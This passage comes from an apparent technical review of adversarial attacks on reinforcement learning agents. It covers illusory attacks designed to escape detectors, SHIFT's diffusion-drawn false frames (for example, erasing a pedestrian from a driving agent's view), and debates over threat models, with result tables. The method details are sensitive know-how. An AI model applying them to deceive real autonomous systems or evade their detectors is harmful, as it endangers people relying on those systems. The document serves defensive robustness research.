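| Contrast and brightness | $\alpha=1.7$, $\beta=40$ | 0.219 |
| Shift | 2 pixels across, 1 up or down | 0.246 |
| Compression artefacts | – | 0.251 |
| Carlini and Wagner | smallest norm | 0.613 |

Most of the edits ruined the returns of both ordinary and norm-trained Pong agents. The Carlini and Wagner attack had the largest LPIPS distance in three of the five games, which supports Korkmaz's argument that a small norm does not guarantee a small perceptual change. However, LPIPS limited the attacker rather loosely here. The definition requires a limit on the distance in every state, but Korkmaz reports each edit's average distance. These averages range from 0.011 to 0.251 across the five games.

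LPIPS is meant to stand in for a human viewer. Korkmaz calls the edits visually imperceptible, while Sun and colleagues reply that people can easily spot the larger rotations and shifts in Pong, and show examples. Neither paper reports a test with human viewers. Fazlija and colleagues ran one for attacks on a photo classifier. Their 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passed only if a statistical test showed that the two average ratings were within 0.2 of each other. All six attacks failed, including three that used diffusion models. The result may not carry over to small grey game frames, which contain less detail to get wrong than photographs do, but it is a good reason not to assume that an image looks real because a diffusion model generated it.

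An attacker also has no reason to stay within a limit based on human perception if the agent runs unattended, because nobody is watching.

Sun and colleagues also object that these edits do not move the ball relative to the paddles. A purifier can therefore often undo them.

### Staying statistically normal

A detector can also look for oddities over many frames. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, designed attacks to escape even the best possible detector of this kind. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of everything the victim observes and does in a normal episode, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution under attack $\nu$. An $\epsilon$-illusory attack lowers the victim's return as far as possible subject to

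$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a limit on the divergence between two distributions of whole trajectories, not a pixel budget. An attack is "perfect" if it changes some observations but the divergence is zero, which means that no test of the victim's observations and actions can detect it better than guessing.

If the divergence per episode is at most $\epsilon=0.02$, Pinsker's inequality implies that a detector that uses data from one episode can catch attacks at a rate at most ten percentage points above its false-alarm rate. The divergence adds up over independent episodes, so after fifty of them it could reach 1, which might be enough for reliable detection.

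Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-step task. It starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and the victim has to choose the right action for the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the expected return from 1 to 0. But the victim then observes A two times out of three, which reveals the attack over repeated trials. The perfect illusory attack always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The victim now observes A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. It is still misled two times out of three, and its expected return is 1/6 (the two states have different rewards).

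In longer tasks, the perfect attack gives the victim a false starting state and simulates the rest of the episode from there. Each false observation follows from the previous one and the victim's last action, so the victim sees a normal episode while its actions take effect in the real environment. The $\epsilon$-illusory attack is instead trained with reinforcement learning, with a penalty that grows whenever the estimated divergence exceeds $\epsilon$.

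This limit represents an automatic detector. In theory it is the strictest limit here, but the experiments were less strict. Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted $\epsilon$ in each environment to the sensitivity of one particular detector, so their tests show only that an attack can escape that detector. They also kept the $\epsilon$-illusory attacks within an L2 budget at each step to make the comparison with older attacks fair. Their tasks had at most 17 sensor readings, and Sun and colleagues say that the method does not scale to images.

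The theory also assumes that the victim does not receive its true reward during the episode. A Pong agent that could see the real score would soon find that it was not getting the points it seemed to be winning.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed ten people videos of two of the tasks. The participants were about equally likely to find normal and $\epsilon$-illusory episodes suspicious, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fazlija and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of result, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. With only ten participants, a real difference is easy to miss.

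*CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents that learn a model of their environment, uses a different version of the "illusory" attack as a baseline. This version penalises each false frame for its distance from a predicted clean frame and keeps the change inside a norm ball. It puts no direct limit on the distribution of trajectories, so a defence that withstands it may still fail against the original attack.

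### How SHIFT draws a false frame

SHIFT extends the idea of a consistent false episode to images. Before the attack, Sun and colleagues train two networks on clean recordings of the environment. One is a diffusion model that generates the next frame from the last four frames and actions. They leave out this history in a tenth of the training examples so that the model also learns what frames look like in general. The other is an autoencoder, which compresses a frame and then rebuilds it. Because it is trained only on clean frames, it tends to rebuild unusual ones badly.

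Neither network depends on the victim, so Sun and colleagues call the attack "policy-agnostic". But SHIFT does use the victim's policy and Q-values during the attack. It generates a false frame as follows.

1. Start with a frame of random noise.
2. Estimate the finished frame $\hat s$ that the diffusion model would produce from it, and find the action the victim would take on seeing $\hat s$.
3. Change the noisy frame to lower the value of that action in the true state $s_t$, with a strength $\Gamma$:
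$$\tilde s\leftarrow\tilde s-\Gamma\,\nabla_{\hat s}\,Q^\pi\big(s_t,\pi(\hat s)\big).$$
4. Remove some of the noise, using a weighted mixture of the model's predictions with and without the history.
5. Adjust the frame to reduce the autoencoder's error in rebuilding it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until five rounds are complete.

In the formula, the victim chooses its action from the false frame, but $Q^\pi$ gives the value of that action in the true state. With a pedestrian on the crossing, driving on has a very low value, so step 3 favours any picture that makes the car drive on. Steps 4 and 5 move the picture back towards ordinary street scenes. A picture of an empty crossing looks ordinary and also makes the car drive on. A larger $\Gamma$ makes the attack more damaging and the frames less realistic.

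Sun and colleagues also prove a theorem about combining guidance from the history and the Q-values. The theorem uses $\log Q^\pi$, which is undefined when $Q^\pi$ is negative, as it often is in Pong. Their algorithm uses $Q^\pi$ itself.

The two versions of SHIFT differ in the history they give the diffusion model. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so its frames stay close to the real scene apart from the change that misleads the victim. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, it adds a car that makes the agent hold back. SHIFT-I uses the history the victim has observed, including earlier false frames, and builds up an imaginary episode. In Freeway it shows the agent a clear path while a real car is in the way, and in the driving example it shows a car that has already passed the crosswalk.

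SHIFT-I also omits the victim's last action from the history, so that the model can generate an image of what would have followed a different action. An agent that compared the image with its last action might notice the mismatch.

Both versions can attack only at the time steps with the largest gap between the best and worst Q-values. If the limit is 25% of time steps, SHIFT-O shows the true frame at the others. Showing true frames would break the illusion SHIFT-I creates, so it keeps drawing false ones and skips only step 3 of its procedure. A SHIFT-I attack with a 25% limit can therefore falsify far more than a quarter of the observations.

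### Realism, history and faithfulness

Sun and colleagues base their definitions on valid states, which are the states that some policy can reach. Let $D(\tilde s)$ be the set of valid states closest to the false observation $\tilde s$ in L2 distance. They define four properties:

- Realistic: the L2 distance from $\tilde s$ to the nearest valid state is at most $\delta_1$.
- Semantics-changing: $D(\tilde s)$ contains a state other than the true state $s$.
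- History-aligned: given the agent's policy and its last $k$ observations, the next state has a positive probability of being in $D(\tilde s)$.
- Trajectory-faithful: the last $k$ observations $o_i$ are close to the true states $s_i$, so that $\sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1}\|o_i-s_i\|_2\le\delta_2$.

The attacker aims to change the semantics, and the other three properties limit how it can do so. Realism represents an observer who inspects a single frame, and history alignment represents one who remembers earlier frames. Faithfulness represents an observer who has some independent knowledge of the true state, for instance from a second camera.

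Realism and faithfulness are themselves norm bounds. Realism limits a perturbed state's L2 distance from some valid state, and faithfulness limits its L2 distance from the true state. Moving a small object, such as the ball in a game, changes a frame only slightly in L2 distance. Sun and colleagues found that the Freeway frames their diffusion model generated from the history were closer to the true frames in L2 distance than PGD frames were, even when PGD had a small budget. SHIFT therefore goes well beyond the usual L-infinity bound, but not necessarily beyond every norm bound.

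The definition of a semantic change also covers changes that don't matter for the decision. Suppose an attacker shifts a whole Pong frame up by one pixel. The nearest valid frame is probably one with the ball and both paddles a pixel higher, so the shift would count as semantics-changing. Yet Sun and colleagues say such shifts barely alter the semantics, since the ball and paddles keep their relative positions. SHIFT relies on the Q-values in step 3 to direct its changes towards things that matter for the decision.

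History alignment is also a weak requirement, because any positive probability satisfies it. For example, a supposedly fair coin that lands heads a hundred times in a row passes at every toss. A detector that added up the evidence over time, like the one in the theory of illusory attacks, would flag the sequence.

Nobody has a list of all valid states for a driving simulator, so the experiments rely on substitutes. Sun and colleagues measure realism by the autoencoder's reconstruction error. They measure history alignment by the Wasserstein-1 distance between consecutive false frames, which reflects how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one frame into the next. They measure faithfulness by comparing the false frame with the true one using LPIPS and SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The table gives the average values for Freeway, where the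 victim used the DP-DQN defence.

| Attack | Reconstruction error | Wasserstein distance (× 0.001) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 4.36 | 1.63 | 0.746 | 0.167 |
| Rotation, 1 degree | 6.41 | 0.80 | 0.824 | 0.035 |
| SHIFT-O | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| SHIFT-I | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.990 | 0.018 |

SHIFT has by far the lowest reconstruction error, but step 5 directly minimises that error, which the other attacks are not designed to do. The Wasserstein distance hardly separates SHIFT from weak PGD or a slight rotation, since the differences are smaller than the standard deviations. It is also an odd measure of history alignment, because a frozen screen would get a perfect score of 0. SHIFT-O's excellent SSIM is probably due largely to the small size of the objects it changes, since erasing a four-pixel ball leaves more than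 99.9% of the frame correct.

Sun and colleagues conclude that current attacks face a "trilemma" and achieve only two of semantic change, history alignment and faithfulness. PGD with a small budget and Korkmaz's milder edits fit the history and stay close to the truth, but do not change the meaning. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and stays fairly close to the truth, but can make objects vanish abruptly. SHIFT-I changes the meaning and keeps its frames consistent with one another, but they drift so far from the truth that one true frame could expose the attack.

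This describes existing attacks and is not a theorem. Sun and colleagues leave open whether a better attack is possible, and their definitions do not rule one out. For example, an attacker might hide a pedestrian from the moment the pedestrian would first have come into view. That would change the meaning of the frames without contradicting anything the car had observed, and it would alter only a small part of each frame. Whether the frames counted as faithful would depend on the choice of $\delta_2$.

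Sun and colleagues also tested SHIFT against three detectors. Two monitored the Wasserstein distance between consecutive Freeway frames and missed SHIFT, but they also missed PGD at 1/255 and a one-degree rotation, so evading them is weak evidence that SHIFT is hard to detect. The third was a classifier based on DIRE, a method for recognising images made by diffusion models. It flagged more than 95% of ordinary diffusion frames and fewer than 5% of SHIFT frames. Its training examples included ordinary diffusion frames but none from SHIFT, so the result is little evidence of how a detector trained to recognise SHIFT would perform.

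### Physical possibility

Physics can limit an attacker too. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes two attacks that falsify a record of past movements. One keeps the altered coordinates within limits on motion. The other, AdvDO, generates the false record with a model of how things move, so the record obeys that model. These limits are only as good as their description of the physics. SHIFT's diffusion model limits attacks on camera images in a similar way, but it has only learned from recordings, so it may draw scenes that could never occur.

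Even if a false scene is physically possible, the attacker still needs a way to show it to the agent, which Gilmer and colleagues treat as a separate question. They point out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which needs no machine learning and works every time. SHIFT needs control over the whole image that reaches the policy.

SHIFT also takes about 0.2 seconds to draw a frame on a workstation, compared with 0.02 seconds for PGD. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but it allows only five frames a second. A typical Atari agent makes fifteen decisions a second, because it acts on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second. The delay is a problem in real traffic, which cannot be paused for the attacker as a simulator can. Adversarial opponents mislead a policy by the way they move in a shared environment. They avoid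 these problems because they do not need access to the camera and everything they do is physically possible.

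## Does an attack outside the stated threat model break the defence?

An attack breaks a defence only if it shows that the defence fails under its stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell attack researchers to test a defence within the limits its designers stated. Suppose the designers promise robustness to changes with an L2 norm of at most 1.5. To break the defence, an attacker must find a harmful change within that limit. Finding a harmful change with an L-infinity norm below 0.1 would be "important and useful research", since it might show that the defence has little practical value, but it would not break the defence, because the designers never promised robustness to such a change.

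The size of the change should be measured in the designers' norm, whichever norm the attacker had in mind. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of about 5.5, far beyond the promised 1.5. Changing only 200 of them by 0.1 gives about 1.4, which is within the bound, so that change would break the defence if it did harm.

The rule exists because scientific claims must be falsifiable. A robustness claim has the form "if the attacker stays within these limits, the policy keeps this much return", so an attacker who ignores the limits cannot contradict it. Without stated limits, the claim that a policy is "robust" is often either impossible to refute, because the designer can dismiss any failure as not what the word meant, or trivial to refute, because a blank screen is enough to make the policy fail. If attackers could choose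 the limits afterwards, every defence would count as broken, and "broken" would describe both a Pong agent that loses to the changes of 1/255 it was trained to resist and one that loses when somebody erases the ball.

Carlini and colleagues also list actions open to an attacker without limits, such as flipping bits in the network's weights, planting a backdoor, or altering an image so much that its meaning changes. They place all of these outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples. That exclusion covers SHIFT, although a change of meaning can cause a policy, unlike a classifier, to make a real mistake.

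### An L1 attack on an L-infinity defence

Carlini and colleagues cite Sharma and Chen (2017), *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, as an example of work that openly departs from a defence's threat model. Sharma and Chen attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that Aleksander Madry's laboratory had trained on images altered by PGD. The laboratory had held a competition to attack the model, in which no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Sharma and Chen called this limit unrealistic and dropped it.

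Their attack, EAD, starts from an image $x_0$ and looks for an altered image $x$ that minimises

$$c\,f(x,t)+\beta\|x-x_0\|_1+\|x-x_0\|_2^2.$$

The term $f$ falls until the classifier prefers the wrong digit $t$ by a chosen margin. The constants $c$ and $\beta$ are weights. The L1 term favours large changes to a few pixels, which an L-infinity limit rules out. Sharma and Chen computed the altered images against three undefended classifiers and tried them on the Madry model. They did the same with PGD, tuning its budget between 0.1 and 1.0. The table gives the results for 1,000 test images.

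| Attacker's goal | Attack | Success rate | Average L1 | Average L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a chosen wrong digit | EAD, margin 50 | 98.5% | 93 | 1.0 |
| a chosen wrong digit | PGD | 68.5% | 188 | 0.6 |
| any wrong digit | EAD, margin 10 | 39.9% | 19 | 0.8 |
| any wrong digit | EAD, margin 50 | 99.6% | 58 | 1.0 |
| any wrong digit | PGD | 99.9% | 271 | 0.8 |

Every average in the last column is at least twice the competition's limit, so these results do not refute the laboratory's claim. Sharma and Chen concluded instead that L-infinity should not be the only measure of visible distortion, because pictures altered by EAD looked much cleaner than pictures altered by PGD with similar L-infinity norms. But those EAD pictures came from the setting with a margin of 10, which succeeded only 39.9% of the time. The setting that almost always succeeded had three times the L1 distortion.

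Sharma and Chen also tried to train the model for a wider limit. With a limit of 0.3, it classified 98.2% of clean digits and 91.1% of attacked ones correctly. With 0.4, both figures fell to 11.35%, the score of a model that always outputs "1". From 0.5 upwards, no training could help, because the attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey. The laboratory therefore could not have met the objection simply by promising robustness within a wider limit.

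Gilmer and colleagues reported that by July 2018 nobody had broken the model within its limit of 0.3, despite many attempts. They then attacked it by changing only background pixels, those more than two steps from any bright pixel of the digit, with no limit on the size of the change. The digits stayed readable, and the model's robustness fell to 0%. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also worked well, and took a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model.

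The rule might look self-serving, because Madry and Dimitris Tsipras helped to build this model and co-wrote the guide that contains the rule. However, Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both the guide and the critique by Gilmer and colleagues.

### The case against the rule

Real attackers need not stay within a norm bound. Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a set of rules in the name of security should give at least one convincing example of a real system to which the rules apply. By their account, Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy meant the norm bound as a toy problem that would be easy to score, because an image changed only slightly can be assumed to keep its label and nobody has to label it again. They hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues found that the best solutions mostly optimised the score directly and did not seem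 to carry over. Yet more than fifty papers had used these rules, and many presented small perturbations as a security danger. A designer who cites security to motivate a defence, then dismisses an attack because it exceeds the norm bound, is being inconsistent.

In reinforcement learning, convenience is an even weaker excuse for considering only faint noise. The environment computes rewards from the true state, so a simulator can score an attack that erases a pedestrian from the image as easily as one that adds faint noise, and nobody has to decide the correct label for the altered image.

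Attackers also change their methods. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their advertisements to get past blockers trained on the previous generation. The researchers trained 48 image classifiers against various attacks and tested them on others, including artificial snow and fog. They scored each classifier's accuracy against an attack, over six attack strengths, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. Over six attacks other than L-infinity, an ordinary classifier averaged 14.0 and one trained against L-infinity changes averaged 42.3. Allowing changes eight times larger in training raised the score against L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average over the other six to 31.8, a decline that a test using only L-infinity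 attacks would have missed.

Users need to know when a system will fail, even if the failure falls outside the stated threat model. Someone deciding whether to ride in a driverless car, for example, wants to know about any situation in which it will hit a pedestrian. Judging a defence only within that model also seems to reward narrow claims, since a designer who claims almost nothing is almost impossible to refute. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead start from the premise that making policies robust requires anticipating the strongest possible attacks.

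These are good arguments for testing outside the threat model and acting on the results, but they do not show that such tests refute the defence's original claim. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" and accept that they match real threats poorly. They defend using these models as a minimum, because a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. A critic can still make the serious objection that the timid designer's claim is too narrow to be useful, without calling the defence broken.

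### Four conclusions and the evidence they need

A very damaging attack may support any of four conclusions: the defence's claim is false, the claim is true but of little practical use, the threat model is badly chosen, or the new attack is stronger than older ones.

An attack shows that a claim is false only if it respects every stated limit and the result falls short of what the designers promised. Return varies between episodes, so the experimenter also needs to run enough of them to rule out bad luck. If a policy's return reliably falls below a proved bound, the proof or the program contains an error. If the designers only ran tests, a stronger attack within the stated limits shows that they overestimated the policy's robustness, although their scores against the older attacks remain valid.

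An attack can exceed the stated limits by mistake, as a dispute over an image classifier showed. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. They tested it under an L-infinity limit of 8/255. In November 2024 four researchers, including Nicholas Carlini, reported an attack that cut its accuracy to nearly zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced much of the drop to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and in each round the code applied the 8/255 limit relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change reached about 30.5/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20.

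The attackers acknowledged the mistake. In the corrected version of their report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) kept to the 8/255 limit and still cut accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. The defence's claim was false, but the first report of near-zero accuracy was also wrong. Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the model. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program. Attacks on policies need the same check, because a program could easily measure each change from the previous altered frame instead of the current unaltered one.

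Only an attack outside the threat model can show that a claim is true but of little practical use. For it to do so, users must have reason to fear an attacker who can carry it out, and the defended agent must lose a lot of return to it. The experimenter should also try the attack on an undefended agent, because a defence that halves the damage is still useful. The scores from Kang and colleagues are mixed evidence. L-infinity training tripled the ordinary classifier's average score, but training against each attack had achieved a score more than twice as high. A defence can also be useful for one purpose and useless for another, so one that protects against slightly faulty position sensors is still useful even if somebody could hack the camera.

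Whether a threat model is badly chosen depends on what its designers meant it to represent, which may not be a security threat. Carlini and colleagues also recommend adversarial tests for estimating how badly a system could fail by chance. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, and an adversarial search may do better. A critic of a threat model should therefore compare the limit it sets with the purpose of that limit, and this may not require attacking the defence. If the limit is supposed to capture changes that people would not notice, a harmful change outside it that people also miss is evidence against it. Sharma and Chen offered their cleaner pictures as such evidence, though they judged them by eye.

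A limit can be too wide as well as too narrow. Researchers usually assume that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. Fort showed a lecture audience two pictures altered by attacks within this limit. The attacks had changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" for one and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other, and the audience mostly agreed with the new answers. If people regularly see a road, it makes little sense to count "road" as a mistake. The evidence is weak because the audience saw only two pictures and chose from a short list of answers. A larger experiment could show how often people agree with the model's new answer.

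The last conclusion, that the new attack is stronger than older ones, requires comparing both attacks on the same defence, under equal limits and with careful tuning. An attack that does more damage because it is allowed to change more has not been shown to be stronger. Even in a careful comparison, which attack is stronger can depend on which norm limits the attacker. In Sharma and Chen's table, EAD is clearly better at producing a chosen wrong digit. When any wrong digit counts, PGD succeeds just as often as EAD, and its changes have a smaller L-infinity norm but a much larger L1 norm.

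### What SHIFT's results support

In the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 paper, Sun and colleagues state that SHIFT "effectively breaks existing defenses". In the introduction, they make the stronger claim that it can "break all known defenses". NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, asks authors to confirm that the abstract and introduction accurately reflect a paper's contributions and scope, and Sun and colleagues answered that theirs do.

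"All known" is wrong because the main results cover only five defences: SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN, CAR-DQN, DP-DQN and DMBP. Sun and colleagues' survey of earlier work names others, including GRAD and PROTECTED, which they left out because training them on images would take too much computation. Whether the attack "breaks" a defence depends on which conclusion the results support.

| Conclusion | Do the SHIFT experiments support it? |
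|---|---|
| The defences' claims are false | Not for SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, since SHIFT does not keep to the norm ball they were trained for |
| The claims are true but of little practical use | Yes, if users face an attacker who knows the true state and controls the whole image |
| The threat model is badly chosen | Yes, if the ball was meant to capture attacks that are hard to notice |
| SHIFT is stronger than older attacks | It does more damage than the older attacks in the comparison, but under different limits |

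The third row contains the paper's main argument. Sun and colleagues write that earlier attackers stayed within the ball to avoid detection. If the ball is meant to represent attacks that escape detection, a false frame that looks ordinary but lies far outside it is a good objection. However, the researchers who introduced the SA penalty also described the set of permitted observations in terms of sensor error. A small ball is a sensible way to model sensor error, and a frame with the pedestrian erased is not evidence against that choice.

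Sun and colleagues state in the abstract that SHIFT goes beyond norm constraints, so a careful reader can work out that "breaks" does not have its usual technical meaning. It would have been more accurate to write that SHIFT greatly reduces the return of five defences by going outside the norm bound that most of them assume, which is still an important result.

SHIFT could also break a defence in the strict sense. Moving or erasing a small object is a small change in the L2 norm, so some of SHIFT's false frames might fit within the L2 budget of a defence like policy smoothing. If such a defence won less often than its theorem guarantees, the guarantee would be false. Sun and colleagues' main experiments do not include a defence of this type.

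### Broad claims with narrow tests

The rule applies only if the designers stated a threat model. Some papers claim robustness in general but support the claim only with tests inside a norm ball. Critics can then fairly test the general claim with attacks outside the ball, as long as they judge it separately from the claim that was tested.

Li and colleagues, for example, claim that their 2025 framework applies universally to attacks on observations. A single frame with the pedestrian erased violates the framework's premise that the best action stays unchanged. This counterexample refutes the universal claim, so there is no need to run an agent. But calling the defence "broken" would wrongly suggest that its results for small perturbations had failed too.

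Other broad claims are ambiguous. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024), which introduced DP-DQN, calls its diffusion purifier "agnostic to the perturbation level". This may mean only that training the purifier does not require an estimate of the attacker's budget, which SHIFT does not disprove. A reader could also take it to mean that the purifier works however large the perturbation is, and SHIFT's results contradict that. An attack paper should quote the sentence and state which reading it is testing. Sun and Zheng were well placed to do this because they also co-wrote the SHIFT paper, which attacks their own defence.

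If a paper states no limits on the attack, refuting its literal claim is too easy to be informative. The attacker learns more by starting within the range of changes that the designers tested. An attack that succeeds there breaks the defence on any reasonable reading of the paper. If the attack works only outside that range, the attacker can report how far outside the changes had to be, measured in the norm the designers used.

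## How did the defences fare against attacks beyond the norm bound, and were the tests fair?

Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT in six environments: the Atari games Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, the first-person shooter Doom, and the city-driving simulator AirSim. The agents saw grey images of 84 by 84 pixels. The victims were an undefended DQN, three agents trained to resist small changes to each pixel (SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN), and two that used diffusion models as purifiers (DP-DQN and DMBP). Every combination had ten runs in which the attacker could act at every time step (frequency 1.0) and ten in which it was limited to a quarter of them (0.25).

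### SHIFT against six agents

The first table gives the average return under SHIFT-O, which draws each false frame from the true history. The first number in each cell is for frequency 1.0 and the second for 0.25.

| Victim | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 75 | 40.3 |
| Plain DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 1.2 / 19.6 | −354 / 55 | 9.8 / 20.8 |
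| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 27.6 | −375 / 62 | 5.4 / 6.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 26.8 | −300 / −38 | 5.2 / 20.7 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −20.0 | 10.2 / 20.8 | −335 / 61 | 0.9 / 20.7 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −9.2 | 21.8 / 28.0 | −116 / 64 | 18.8 / 17.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −9.8 | 22.0 / 31.0 | −185 / 65 | 20.8 / 22.8 |

The second table gives the same figures for SHIFT-I, which builds up an imaginary episode.

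| Victim | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 12.2 / 6.2 | −318 / −326 | 6.2 / 10.0 |
| SA-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 19.4 / 19.6 | −337 / −31 | 3.7 / 8.6 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.8 | −310 / −289 | 5.1 / 7.5 |
| CAR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 15.0 / 17.2 | −336 / −20 | 0.6 / 3.9 |
| DP-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 10.6 / 7.4 | −303 / −252 | 4.8 / 10.5 |
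| DMBP | −20.6 / −20.2 | 19.2 / 14.6 | −302 / −256 | 6.2 / 9.4 |

In Pong, every agent lost heavily. The purifiers helped a little against SHIFT-O, especially at the lower frequency, and hardly at all against SHIFT-I.

The defences look better in Freeway, but perhaps not because they resisted the attacks. SHIFT-O at full frequency left the plain DQN with 1.2 points and SA-DQN with 19.4. Under SHIFT-I, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN scored between 19.4 and 20.8 at both frequencies. However, Sun and Zheng found in 2024 that an agent can earn about 21 points by always moving forward, whatever is on the screen, and that WocaR-DQN fell back on this when the noise was strong. Both defences may have stopped responding to the screen in these tests, and a record of their actions would show whether they did.

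In AirSim, SA-DQN did clearly worse than the plain DQN under SHIFT-O at both frequencies. CAR-DQN did clearly worse than the plain DQN at full frequency but matched it at 0.25. WocaR-DQN's average was also lower at full frequency, but its standard deviation of 5.0 was nearly as large as that average. The purifiers kept about twice as much return as the plain DQN against SHIFT-O at full frequency, but lost that advantage against SHIFT-I.

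In Doom, SHIFT-O did little harm to five of the six agents when it could attack only a quarter of the steps. Some of the other Doom averages are hard to interpret. For example, SA-DQN's average of −31 under SHIFT-I has a standard deviation of 206, which suggests that the agent played almost normally in some episodes and failed badly in others. With ten runs, the standard error of that average is about 65.

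Every agent did badly in the remaining Atari games. Under SHIFT-O at full frequency, no agent scored more than 20 in BankHeist or more than 1,100 in RoadRunner. Without an attack, the plain DQN scored 680 in BankHeist and 13,500 in RoadRunner. Under SHIFT-I at full frequency, every agent scored 0 in both games, except for CAR-DQN, which scored 260 in RoadRunner.

Sun and colleagues also added DMBP to agents trained with PPO, and for these they reported the return without an attack, which was 22.5 on Highway, a driving task with continuous actions. An older norm-bounded attack, which tries to change the agent's action as much as possible, reduced it to 16.8. SHIFT-O reduced it to 4.4 and SHIFT-I to 2.5. In Pong, the PPO agent with DMBP scored 20.8 under PGD with a budget of 1/255 and −12.3 under SHIFT-O. This is good evidence for the SHIFT paper's main argument, because the same purifier worked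 well against the older attacks and poorly against SHIFT.

### Old and new attacks on DP-DQN

The main comparison between attacks used DP-DQN in Freeway. MinBest, the attack by Huang and colleagues, lowers the probability of the agent's best action. PA-AD trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the direction of each perturbation. The "changed actions" column gives the share of steps at which the false frame changed the agent's action. Both detectors in the last column monitor how much the picture changes between consecutive frames, and they agreed in every case.

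| Attack | Return | Changed actions | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | missed |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | caught |
| MinBest, 1/255 | 30.2 | 3.7% | caught |
| MinBest, 15/255 | 29.4 | 7.3% | caught |
| PA-AD, 1/255 | 30.8 | 6.5% | missed |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | caught |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | missed |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% | missed |
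| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | missed |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | missed |

SHIFT-O changed slightly fewer of the agent's actions than the rotation did, but reduced its reward much more. This makes sense because SHIFT uses the agent's Q-values to look for mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while the rotation is the same in every frame.

All the attacks in the table acted at every step. When SHIFT-O could attack only a quarter of the steps, DP-DQN scored 28.0, slightly more than it did under a constant one-degree rotation. SHIFT-O's advantage over the older attacks in this experiment therefore depends on attacking often.

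Another weakness of the comparison is that Sun and colleagues probably reused some older results for the norm-bounded attacks. Four of the six comparable results in the SHIFT paper are identical, including the standard deviations, to those Sun and Zheng published in 2024 for the faster version of DP-DQN. In the 2024 tests, the purifier's settings depended on the attack. In Freeway it took two denoising steps against a budget of 1/255 and four against larger budgets, and in Pong the amount of added noise also varied. Settings chosen to suit the older attacks would make those attacks look weaker beside SHIFT.

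It is also unclear whether all the attacks faced the same defence. The 2024 version of DP-DQN purified each observation without using earlier ones, but Sun and colleagues mention "two history-based defenses", apparently DMBP and DP-DQN. If they used SHIFT to attack a newer version of DP-DQN, SHIFT could have faced a stronger defence than the other attacks did, since history should help a purifier. Running every attack on the same agent, with settings fixed in advance, would solve both problems.

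### Image edits by Korkmaz

Korkmaz tested image edits such as blurring and rotation on agents trained with SA-DDQN, a version of SA-DQN, and with RADIAL. The measure of damage, called impact, allows for differences in how well the agents play when nobody attacks:

$$I=\frac{\text{clean score}-\text{attacked score}}{\text{clean score}-\text{lowest score}}.$$

An impact of 0 means the edit did no harm, and an impact of 1 means the agent got the lowest score assigned to the game. The table gives averages over ten runs.

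| Edit | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: plain | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: plain |
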